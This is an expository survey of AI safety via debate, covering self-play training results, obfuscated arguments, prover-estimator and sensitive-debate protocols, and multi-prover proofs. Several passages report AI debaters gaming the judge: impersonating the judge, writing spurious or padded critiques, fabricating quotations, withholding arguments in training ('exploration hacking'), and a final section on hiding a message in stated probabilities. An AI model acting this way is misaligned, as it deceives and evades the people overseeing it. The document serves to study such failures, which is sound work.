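These experiments used debaters that had not trained against each other, so they cannot show which behaviour the game rewards. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on debates against itself. The trained model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time and used more evidence from the text under discussion. The researchers did not attribute this mainly to refutation, the mechanism in the original proposal. They thought training with both sides in view also discouraged tricks that exploit the judge.

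A much larger test came in August 2026, when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The model learned two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob wrote a critique after reading the solution but not Alice's private reasoning. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The baseline had no Bob, and Alice trained on the judge's verdicts alone.

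Without Bob, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another player. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model rewarded using the true answers. The two-point gain from debate is modest, and probably matters less than avoiding the collapse in accuracy, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

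Kenton and colleagues also tried something close to blind play, in which the judge compared two solutions that the model had written separately. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline. A critique by a player who had read the first solution did protect the judge.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that debate training without a limit of this kind will usually end with players fooling the judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions got better, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

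Even under the word limit, Bob wasn't especially honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he was rewarded when Alice lost. He pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, Bob made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question.

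Letting Alice read the critique and reply to it made the weakened judge more reliable. With the normal judge, early tests showed no benefit from a reply. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that one reaction is usually enough for a judge that does its own checking.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob reads Alice's counts and also knows which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest player can often prevent an opponent from knowing which part of an argument is wrong. They had people debate physics questions and changed the rules whenever somebody found a dishonest trick. For example, they added a form of cross-examination to deal with ambiguous claims. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both players know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

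A dishonest player can build such an argument without knowing where the mistake will be:

1. Choose a claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it would support your answer and that an honest player might plausibly make it.
3. Argue for it, and repeat.

If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but an opponent who can't evaluate the claims can't tell which one.

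Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes. A dishonest player who wants to deny this picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest player who could always tell which one could also find the factors, which is far harder than showing that they exist. The honest player can therefore only insist that there's a mistake somewhere.

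The dishonest player can object to an honest argument in the same words. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated. The judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring large numbers, so Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that honest arguments could be just as long and fragile.

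Seeing the other player's moves helps a player only to the extent that he can evaluate them, so an honest player facing such an argument is in much the same position as the blind Bob. He can read every step, but if one of a thousand steps is wrong and he has to guess which, he has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

The PSPACE result avoids this problem by assuming that the players have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the players are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in a smaller class called MA, roughly those with a written proof that a fast, randomised check can verify. Writing out the whole argument is often impossible too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short when broken into steps an AI can judge, but far too long when broken into steps a person can judge.

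### Training may not reach the equilibrium

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training has to find it, and Irving and colleagues described one way training might fail. Both players learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One player then starts lying again and wins for a while.

In theory, Alice should choose the answer that does best against the worst possible reply. In training, she only faces the current Bob's replies. If Bob stops using some objection, Alice is no longer penalized for the mistake it would have caught. Training against a pool of earlier Bobs can help, especially if Alice has to face whichever one does best against her current answers. But storing a pool of large models takes a lot of space, and Irving and colleagues point out that a pool doesn't always work and isn't always needed. Later versions of AlphaGo did without the pool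 that the first version used.

A model might also withhold good arguments on purpose during training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest, including that training has come close to the equilibrium of the whole game. A model could prevent training from getting that close by never trying certain good arguments, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

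In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small Llama models with prover–estimator debate, a version designed to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy, but the models made almost no progress. One model broke a claim about a long text into simpler claims, and the other estimated how likely each was to be true. After 100 rounds of training, the first model had barely changed and its average reward was still mostly negative. The second model's estimates showed no steady improvement. In a sample debate from a larger model, the simpler claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimates stayed close to 50%.

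Guan and Hou argue that this reflects a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, not just a lack of scale. Their evidence is weak. The main model had only 1 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the rewards were noisy. Runs with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. The models hardly changed during training, so the results show little about where successful training would lead.

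To check for cycles, Kenton and colleagues had each version of Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both debaters improved, Alice until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. This doesn't show that they had reached the equilibrium, since Bob may have stopped improving while better critiques still existed. Buhl and colleagues suggest the more demanding test of freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward drops sharply, the two were not at equilibrium.

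## Debate rules that decide who commits before whom

A debate needs a rule for when each player must commit to an answer. Changing only this rule can change the final answer, even if the players know the same facts and want the same things. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studied a game simple enough to solve by hand.

Several AI agents know the correct answer to a question, and a person doesn't. The agents answer one at a time, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the person has to accept their answer. If they disagree, each agent presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the person picks the answer with the most evidence. Evidence for the correct answer is slightly more convincing, so when there are two possible answers, the person picks the majority's answer, or the correct one if there is a tie. The person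 then credits one agent, chosen at random from those who gave the winning answer.

An agent earns 1 if it gets the credit. It also loses a small amount, say 0.1, if the person ends up with the correct answer. Its reward therefore depends mostly on getting the credit, but is slightly higher when the person is wrong.

### Two agents tell the truth and three lie

With two agents, the second always tells the truth. If the first has answered correctly, the second gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average by agreeing and −0.1 by disagreeing, because it loses the tie. If the first has answered wrongly, the second gets 0.9 by telling the truth, because it wins the tie alone, and 0.5 by agreeing. The first agent can work this out, so it also tells the truth, since a wrong answer would leave it on the losing side.

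With three agents there are no ties. The third agent's average payoff depends on what the other two have said:

| The other two answers | It answers correctly | It answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| One of each | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 0.33 |

The third agent joins the majority if there is one, and otherwise picks the wrong answer. If the first agent answers correctly, the second can agree, in which case the third agrees too and each gets 0.23. But the second gets 0.5 if it gives the wrong answer, because the third then joins it, so it answers wrongly. If the first agent answers wrongly, the second does too, since otherwise it would end up alone. The first agent will therefore face two wrong answers whatever it says, so it joins them for 0.33, and all three answer wrongly.

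Sornwanee proves that the pattern continues, with an even number of agents all answering correctly and an odd number all answering wrongly. The pattern reverses if the agents slightly prefer the person to be right but the truth is slightly harder to argue for. Two well-meaning agents would then both answer wrongly, because an agent that told the truth would lose the tie.

Sornwanee considers only the case where the agents answer in turn. The next calculation, which is not in the paper, keeps the same payoffs but has the three agents answer at the same time.

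The table still gives each agent's payoffs, but no agent knows which row it is in. An agent that expects the other two to both answer correctly, or both answer wrongly, does best to do the same, so three correct answers and three wrong answers are both Nash equilibria. A two-to-one split is not an equilibrium, because the agent in the minority would gain by switching. If each of the others independently answers correctly with probability *p*, answering correctly is better when *p* is above about 57%.

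Hiding the earlier answers therefore makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each agent also gets 0.33 in the wrong equilibrium instead of 0.23, so the agents would choose that one if they could coordinate. With two agents, the order makes no difference because telling the truth is a dominant strategy.

The switch between odd and even numbers of debaters depends on a judge who adds up evidence without asking why an agent selected it, so it is a poor guide to how many debaters to use. But it does show that a debater may lie because of what it expects later speakers to do, even when it would have told the truth with one fewer rival.

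### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of commitment to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that neither player can find. In ordinary debate, Bob has to say where the mistake in Alice's argument is. In this version, he only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice then has to say where his probabilities are wrong.

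Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice starts by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "most of these must be true", determines how they settle the claim.
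3. Bob reads the subclaims and gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them. He doesn't yet know which subclaim Alice will pursue, or in which direction she will say he is wrong about it.
4. Alice reads Bob's probabilities and picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human judge checks the current claim directly.

The game is zero-sum, and Alice's reward has three parts. A random draw comes up yes with Bob's opening probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. In each later round the protocol checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit his old one. It draws true or false for the subclaims from his new probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If Bob's earlier probability for this claim was *p*, Alice gets

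*r*^*k* · *s* · (outcome − *p*),

where *s* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In the last round, the outcome is the judge's verdict. The round number *k* counts down from *d* to 0 and *r* is less than 1, so the stakes rise as the debate goes on.

### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

In the RSA-2048 example, neither player can find the number's factors. A quick test shows both players that it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, and as far as either player can tell, each is equally likely to be the false one.

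In prover-estimator debate, Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. This fits his opening estimate that the number has no chance of being prime, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She must now pick a subclaim and say in which direction 90% is wrong. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages

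0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

"Too high" also averages zero. She has also lost the opening reward that an honest answer would have earned her. Hiding the mistake from Bob doesn't help, because she has also hidden it from herself.

If Alice knew where the factor was, she could say "too high" about that range and gain 0.9. The theory rules this out by letting Bob use everything Alice can compute. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of the method, Irving acknowledges that Bob has to know what Alice knows, and thinks this is plausible if the two are similar models and Bob can read Alice's reasoning or context. The argument fails if Alice is a much stronger model.

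An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most published studies support it. Suppose 60 of 90 studies support it, *r* is 1/4, and only one round comes before the judge's check. Bob says the claim is certainly false, so Alice loses the opening reward of 1/16. She says his probability is too low and lists the studies.

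If Bob is now honest about the studies, they imply the claim is true, and Alice gains 1/4. To stay consistent with his lie, he must instead cast doubt on at least 15 of the 60 supporting studies. He can spread this doubt evenly by saying that a random 15 are wrong, which gives each study a 75% chance of being right. He then passes the consistency check, but Alice picks one of the 60 and says that 75% is too low. When the judge confirms the study, she gains 1 − 0.75 = 1/4. Either way, Bob gains 1/16 from his lie and loses 1/4.

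### Arguments that depend on every step

This works because 60 out of 90 is a comfortable majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each subclaim's probability leaves at most a ρε chance of getting the main claim wrong. They set *r* to 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is 4. If only 46 of the 90 studies supported the claim, a single bad study would overturn it, and ρ would be 46. Bob could then deny the claim completely while being only about 2 percentage points off on each study. If a proof needs all *q* of its steps to be correct, its ρ is *q*.

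Alice's argument needs to be stable only when she is honest. If her claim is false, Bob can hold down her average reward whether or not her argument is stable. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol returns no answer where stability fails, so instability doesn't lead to false answers, but it may lead to very few answers. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, points out that most real computations have at least one unstable step. For example, someone may misread the question and then gather plenty of independent evidence.

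Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol rejects fragile honest arguments along with dishonest ones. Barnes would like a protocol that accepts fragile arguments when the debaters understand the subject well enough to know which part would contain a mistake.

The definition of stability has also changed. The 2025 version of the proof used Bob's probability for each subclaim given the earlier ones, which led to an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error by using the overall probability of each subclaim.

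### What Bob has to compute

Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The theorem gives him a circuit, or fixed sequence of simple operations, whose size is of the order of

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²,

and which can consult Alice's strategy at every step. Here *q* is the number of subclaims in a round, *n* is the length of the question, *d* is the number of rounds and η is the average gain that Bob may still allow Alice. The first two factors multiply to 128 with two subclaims and to about 10.7 billion with ten. They grow so fast because Bob has to give a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of true and false. This bound is no use for a claim with 90 subclaims, like the one about the studies.

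The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by repeated correction. It starts by treating all combinations as equally likely. If some test that uses Alice's strategy can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, on average over many questions, the procedure shifts them in the direction the test indicates and checks again. A limited number of corrections is provably enough. But each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody can run the procedure. The proof shows that a good Bob of this size exists, but training would have to find him some other way. UK AISI suspects that any general method of finding him needs exponential time.

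The players also choose their strategies in the opposite order to their moves. Within a round, Bob commits to his probabilities before Alice picks a subclaim. But the proof constructs Bob's strategy for a particular strategy of Alice's, so hers has to be fixed first. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. If nearly all the questions have stable arguments that Alice knows how to make, her answers in any such equilibrium are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error that the designer chooses. This probability is an average over questions, so she may still be wrong about particular ones.

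Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, much like the faster follower updates in preference training. In their unsuccessful experiment, Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover. However, they trained the estimator to match a stronger language model's verdicts and did not use the zero-sum reward, so they tested only part of the game.

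### Honesty without knowing the other player's strategy

Three of the people behind the corrected proof went on to design a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice has to commit to more and Bob to less:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If her answers don't add up to the claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
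2. Bob may show that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit. If he is right, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. At the bottom, the human judge checks one claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was correct.

Suppose again that Alice says 60 of 90 studies support a claim, but this time the claim is false. At least 15 of the 60 must be bad, so even if Bob has no idea which ones, he has at least a 15/60 = 1/4 chance of picking a bad one at random. If Alice says that only 46 support it, there might be just one bad study among them, and Bob would have little chance of picking it. He objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

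For other rules, Bob gives each subclaim a weight and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Any set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them must have a total weight of at least 1. Bob chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest sum, ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form such a set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 60 studies has a weight of 1/15, so ρ is 4.

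Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. If each round has 90 subclaims, checking everything would take 729,000 judgments. If the debate is instead repeated 300 times, Bob catches a lie at least once about 99% of the time, and only 300 judgments are needed.

When Alice has a stable argument for the truth, she wins every debate by giving it, whatever Bob does. Bob can catch a false claim by following the sampling rule, whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both players. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's strategy or update his probabilities when training changes it. Alice gains nothing from knowing those probabilities, provided that she can't see his draw before committing to her answers. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee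 in prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to train for, but haven't run any experiments. The reward for honesty in a single debate can be small, since a lying Alice may still win up to 63 times in 64. Where the truth has no stable argument, an honest Alice loses at once, so she might do better in a single debate by inventing a stable argument for the wrong answer. Repeating the debate fixes this, because one false answer to the judge is enough to expose her.

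Random sampling also works badly when the answer depends on every step. In the prime-counting debate from the last section, a total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2. With a billion numbers and 30 rounds, a Bob who samples at random catches a false total in about one in a billion debates.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without learning something about how the judge thinks. Suppose that every step of an argument has a ρ of at least some fixed value, that the final claims are all different, and that a checker can only ask the judge about these claims. If the checker asks *m* questions, some set of final claims would reverse the conclusion, yet the checker has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of asking about any of them. To be right at least 90% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, the checker therefore needs at least 0.8ρ^*d* questions,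 which is 52 with ρ = 4 and three rounds. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. Complexity theorists have overcome similar limits by using the code of the program that does the checking, but Li and colleagues doubt that anybody could do this with human judgment.

Bob never makes a counterargument in either protocol. In one he gives probabilities, and in the other he objects to the structure or picks a subclaim at random. Both protocols therefore lack the critiques that helped judges in ordinary debate. One open problem UK AISI lists is how to restore counterarguments without also restoring obfuscated arguments.

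### Knowing which arguments the other side has

A judge can also commit before the debaters do, by publishing a rule for choosing the winner. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) examines how well such a rule can work if the debaters present their arguments at the same time and can only use arguments the judge can verify. The answer depends on whether each debater knows which arguments the other has.

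In one example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue for opposite answers, and each must name four historical cases. The first has 32 cases to choose from and the second has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from their doing so. But the first economist can choose among 35,960 sets of four, and the second among only 70. A rule unrelated to economics, such as one favouring countries with seven letters in their names, can reward this flexibility.

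Suppose each economist knows which cases the other can use. The politician randomly highlights about 0.45% of all possible sets for each side and announces that a highlighted set beats any unhighlighted one. For each pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance and publishes the winner. The stronger economist will have about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker one usually none. If the weaker one has any, the stronger one knows which and can look for a set that beats it. This rule picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. As the stronger side's advantage in number of arguments grows, the error rate falls faster than one over any power of that advantage.

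If the economists don't know each other's cases, the stronger one can't pick a set to beat the other's. The politician can instead publish a random ranking of all the sets and let the higher-ranked one win. Each economist then names the highest-ranked set they have, and knowing the other's cases wouldn't help. The weaker economist wins only if the highest-ranked set is one of theirs, and the chance of that is 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.19%. This is still very accurate, but the error is more than 50 times the bound for economists who know each other's cases. Heckett and Conitzer also show that in some games of this kind, no rule can do much better. If the side that should win has *m* arguments and the other has *n*, every rule in these games errs at least *n*/(2*m*) of the time.

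These rules show what is possible but would be hard to use. Written out in full, the politician's rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Even finding out whether a perfect rule exists for a general debate is NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

When debaters can't see each other's options, more arguments can make the judge less accurate. In one example, the player who should lose has one randomly chosen move from rock-paper-scissors, and the player who should win has only the move that beats it. The ordinary rules then always pick the right winner. Heckett and Conitzer prove that if the player who should win instead has all three moves and can't see the other's move, every rule picks the wrong player at least one time in six. That player can no longer infer its opponent's move from its own options.

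## Questioning provers who are kept apart

Detectives interview suspects in separate rooms. Two suspects may have agreed on a false story beforehand, but each has to answer without knowing what the other is being asked, so they may contradict each other on a detail they forgot to settle. If they could hear each other's interviews, they could adjust their answers to match.

Complexity theorists study a similar game between a trustworthy verifier with little computing power and one or more provers who have a lot of computing power and may lie. In a debate, an opponent reads a lie and exposes it by attacking it. When provers are kept apart, the verifier can catch them lying by comparing their answers, even if they are working together.

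### A colouring that doesn't exist

Draw four points and join every pair with a line, which makes six lines. A proper colouring gives the two ends of every line different colours. With only red, green and blue, at least two of the four points must share a colour, and a line joins them, so no proper colouring exists. Carol and Dave claim to have one anyway. The verifier tests them in three steps:

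1. Pick one of the six lines at random and ask Carol for the colours of both its ends.
2. Pick one of those two ends at random and ask Dave for its colour.
3. Accept if Carol's two colours differ and Dave's colour matches the one she gave for the same point.

Without Dave, Carol could pass by answering "red and green" every time. The verifier asks Dave about a single point without telling him which line it came from, so his plan amounts to one fixed colour for each point. Any such plan gives at least one line the same colour at both ends, and the verifier picks such a line at least one time in six. Carol must then name two different colours, so she disagrees with Dave's plan at one end or both, and at least half the time the verifier asks Dave about an end where they disagree. The pair therefore fails at least 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 of the time and passes at most 11 times in 12.

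Carol and Dave can do exactly this well by colouring the points red, green, blue and blue. But if the verifier plays 50 rounds, one after another and with fresh random choices each time, their chance of passing them all is (11/12)⁵⁰, or about 1.3%. If a drawing has a proper colouring, honest provers can agree on one in advance and always pass.

The two liars may plan together freely before the questions start, so each can know the other's policy. They can even share a list of random numbers, because the list only selects one of their possible joint plans, and no joint plan passes more than 11 times in 12. But if either liar also hears the other's question, they can pass every time. If Dave hears Carol's question, they can agree to call the lower-numbered end of every line red and the higher-numbered end green. If Carol hears Dave's question, she can repeat his planned colour for that point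 and pick a different colour for the other end.

The test gets weaker as the drawing gets bigger. If only one line in a million is wrong, the verifier needs about six million rounds for a 95% chance of catching the liars. Theorists get around this by making the provers encode the colouring so that a single mistake shows up in many places.

### How much separation adds in theory

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with two separated provers in 1988, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund worked out their exact power in 1991. The provers have unlimited computing power and cooperate, but they can't communicate while the verifier questions them. A verifier that runs in polynomial time and uses random numbers can settle exactly the problems in NEXP, which are those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The solutions may be exponentially long. For example, a short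 program might describe a drawing of points joined by lines, with more points than anyone could list, and the verifier could find out whether three colours are enough to give every two joined points different colours. With a single prover, it could settle only the problems in PSPACE, the same class as in ordinary debate.

Feige and Kilian (1997) gave the matching results for refereed games, in which one prover argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and each exchanges private messages with the referee. With one round of questions and answers, the referee can settle the problems in PSPACE. If the number of rounds can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the referee can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

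| Game | Provers' aims | What each prover reads | Problems the verifier can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Opposed | All earlier arguments | PSPACE |
| Refereed game, one round | Opposed | Only its own question | PSPACE |
| Refereed game, many rounds | Opposed | Only its own exchange with the referee | EXP |
| Separated provers | Shared | Only its own exchange with the verifier | NEXP |

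Each class contains the ones above it. Private messages make a long game harder to solve for the same reason that hiding a hand does in rock-paper-scissors. A computer can work through an open debate one line of argument at a time, reusing the same memory for each. When messages are hidden, it has to solve the whole game at once.

Chen, McCauley and Singh point out that in most games of this kind, the provers either work as a team or compete directly. There are also intermediate degrees of secrecy. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz study debates of "partial and zero information", which limit what the prover can see of its opponent's side.

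The game with the largest class isn't always the best choice for a developer, because a larger class doesn't make a game safer. The theorems assume provers with unlimited computing power, and an honest prover may need it, since just writing down the solution to a NEXP problem can take exponential time. The theorems also assume that the provers are perfectly separated, and even a small leak between them makes the colouring test worthless.

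Human judgement is a further problem because the proofs behind the single-prover and two-prover results turn a computation into algebra, and this requires a full description of every step. The verifier can ask a person for an opinion but has no code for the process that produces it, so the person's judgement is more like a black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the main theorems about single provers are false once a computation can consult a black box. The same is true of the two-prover theorem. The result for open debate still holds, so debate may be more useful for questions that depend on human judgement than a game that looks more powerful in theory.

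### Cross-examining a copy

Separation can also help inside a debate. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to their physics debates because dishonest players kept avoiding refutation by being vague.

Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three of them are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks her claim about the lower range, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks her claim about the upper range, she lists 5 and 7. She can defend each claim on some reading of "between", but together the two claims count 5 twice.

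Here Bob could simply explain the trick. That was much harder in a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, where "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings. By the time the honest player had explained how the other player was switching between these meanings, the judge could often no longer follow the argument.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice whether each range includes 5. The copy has read the debate only up to the point where she made her claims, so it doesn't know which claim he will attack and can't choose the reading that suits her best.

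| Lower range includes 5 | Upper range includes 5 | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The ranges overlap, so adding the counts is wrong |
| Yes | No | The upper range contains only one prime |
| No | Yes | The lower range contains only two primes |
| No | No | Both counts are wrong |

If he asks several copies of Alice and their answers differ, he can show the judge the contradiction. Like Carol and Dave, the copies have to agree without knowing what has happened to the others.

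Making such a copy of a language model only requires deleting the later messages from its input. Human players can't forget what came later, so Barnes and Christiano had them go back to the earlier point in the debate, commit to an answer and play on from there. They also suggested using teams of two, with one member out of the room, but hadn't tried it.

In theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Unlike the theorem about cooperating provers, this result still holds when the computation includes a black box, such as human judgement, but it requires the two sides to be real opponents who both play optimally.

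Barnes and Christiano also thought that the game with cross-examination might have no equilibrium. A player wants its copies to agree with one another but be unpredictable to its opponent. They illustrated the problem with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. Teammates choose separately using the same policy, and a team whose moves differ loses to a team whose moves match. If neither team matches, they tie. A team that randomises will sometimes fail to match, so it always does better by picking the single best move against the other team's policy. But if both teams play a single move, at least one of them can gain by switching. A random number that teammates shared and their opponents couldn't see would solve the problem in this small game. It is an open question whether training a real debater would run into the same problem.

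### Checking one step of a long computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned cross-examination into a formal protocol, which they call doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the players and the judge. An honest player needs little more computing power than it would need to solve the problem alone, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

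In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the computation and Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step and the earlier results it uses, even if the computation has a million steps. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a person would need to read only a few sentences.

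Without cross-examination, the judge still needs to check only one step, but has more to read. The players keep halving the computation, as in the prime-counting debate, and Alice describes its state at each halfway point. For a million-step computation, the judge has to read about 20 snapshots of everything in memory.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version treats each human judgement as random. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The players then draw an answer at random with that probability and continue from there. Since neither player can trust the other to make the draw, they do it together:

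1. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Bob asks a copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the result is at most Alice's stated probability, the answer is yes.

If Alice's probability is 0.75 and the two copies choose 0.9 and 0.3, the sum is 1.2. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.2, which is below 0.75, so the answer is yes. If Bob's copy could see the 0.3 before it chose, it could choose 0.5 instead of 0.9, which would make the result 0.8 and the answer no. When neither copy can see the other's number, the draw is fair as long as at least one of them chooses at random.

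Bob can stop the debate in any round by disputing Alice's probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob disagrees, the judge asks a group of people whether they see a serious flaw in it. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%. Otherwise Bob wins.

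When both players follow the protocol as well as they can, a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, so the judge would have to repeat the debate to be confident. The number of human judgements depends on *K*, which is defined so that if the probabilities of the individual judgements shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K*δ. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed question. This number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is too large to be practical. For some computations, *K* is as large as the number of steps, and the protocol then saves no work.

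Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the players can predict human judgements very accurately, and that people could check the whole argument if they had enough time. The second assumption excludes obfuscated arguments, in which finding the mistake could take the honest player exponential time, so the protocol doesn't solve that problem.

It also relies on at least one of the two players being honest and able to do the whole computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one prover is sometimes enough. The result covers computations whose final answer stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. The prover first commits to its list of judgements by sending a short checksum, and the verifier then chooses which ones to inspect. The commitment replaces the second, separated prover used in the colouring test, because the prover has to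 settle its answers before it knows the questions.

Suppose errors in 1% of the judgements can't change the final answer. A liar then has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it, and about 300 random checks would find at least one false judgement 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to prove that the prover asked the right questions, which takes most of the technical work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no method with a single prover can cover every computation. If the final answer depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

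### Winning honestly and still passing on a message

Cross-examination can expose a false claim, but it doesn't stop a player from using true claims to influence the judge's beliefs about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A player who correctly argues that it's unsafe can choose among many pieces of good evidence. It can influence the judge's beliefs about who is to blame by choosing evidence that hints at poor maintenance, even though the debate is only about safety.

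In doubly-efficient debate, Alice could use the probabilities she has to state in every round to reveal whether a hidden claim is true. Bob can't object to tiny errors in them, because his own estimate isn't exact. In each round, Alice makes an honest estimate, then adds a small amount Δ if the claim is true or subtracts Δ if it's false. The copies still make a fair draw, but with a probability that Alice has shifted slightly.

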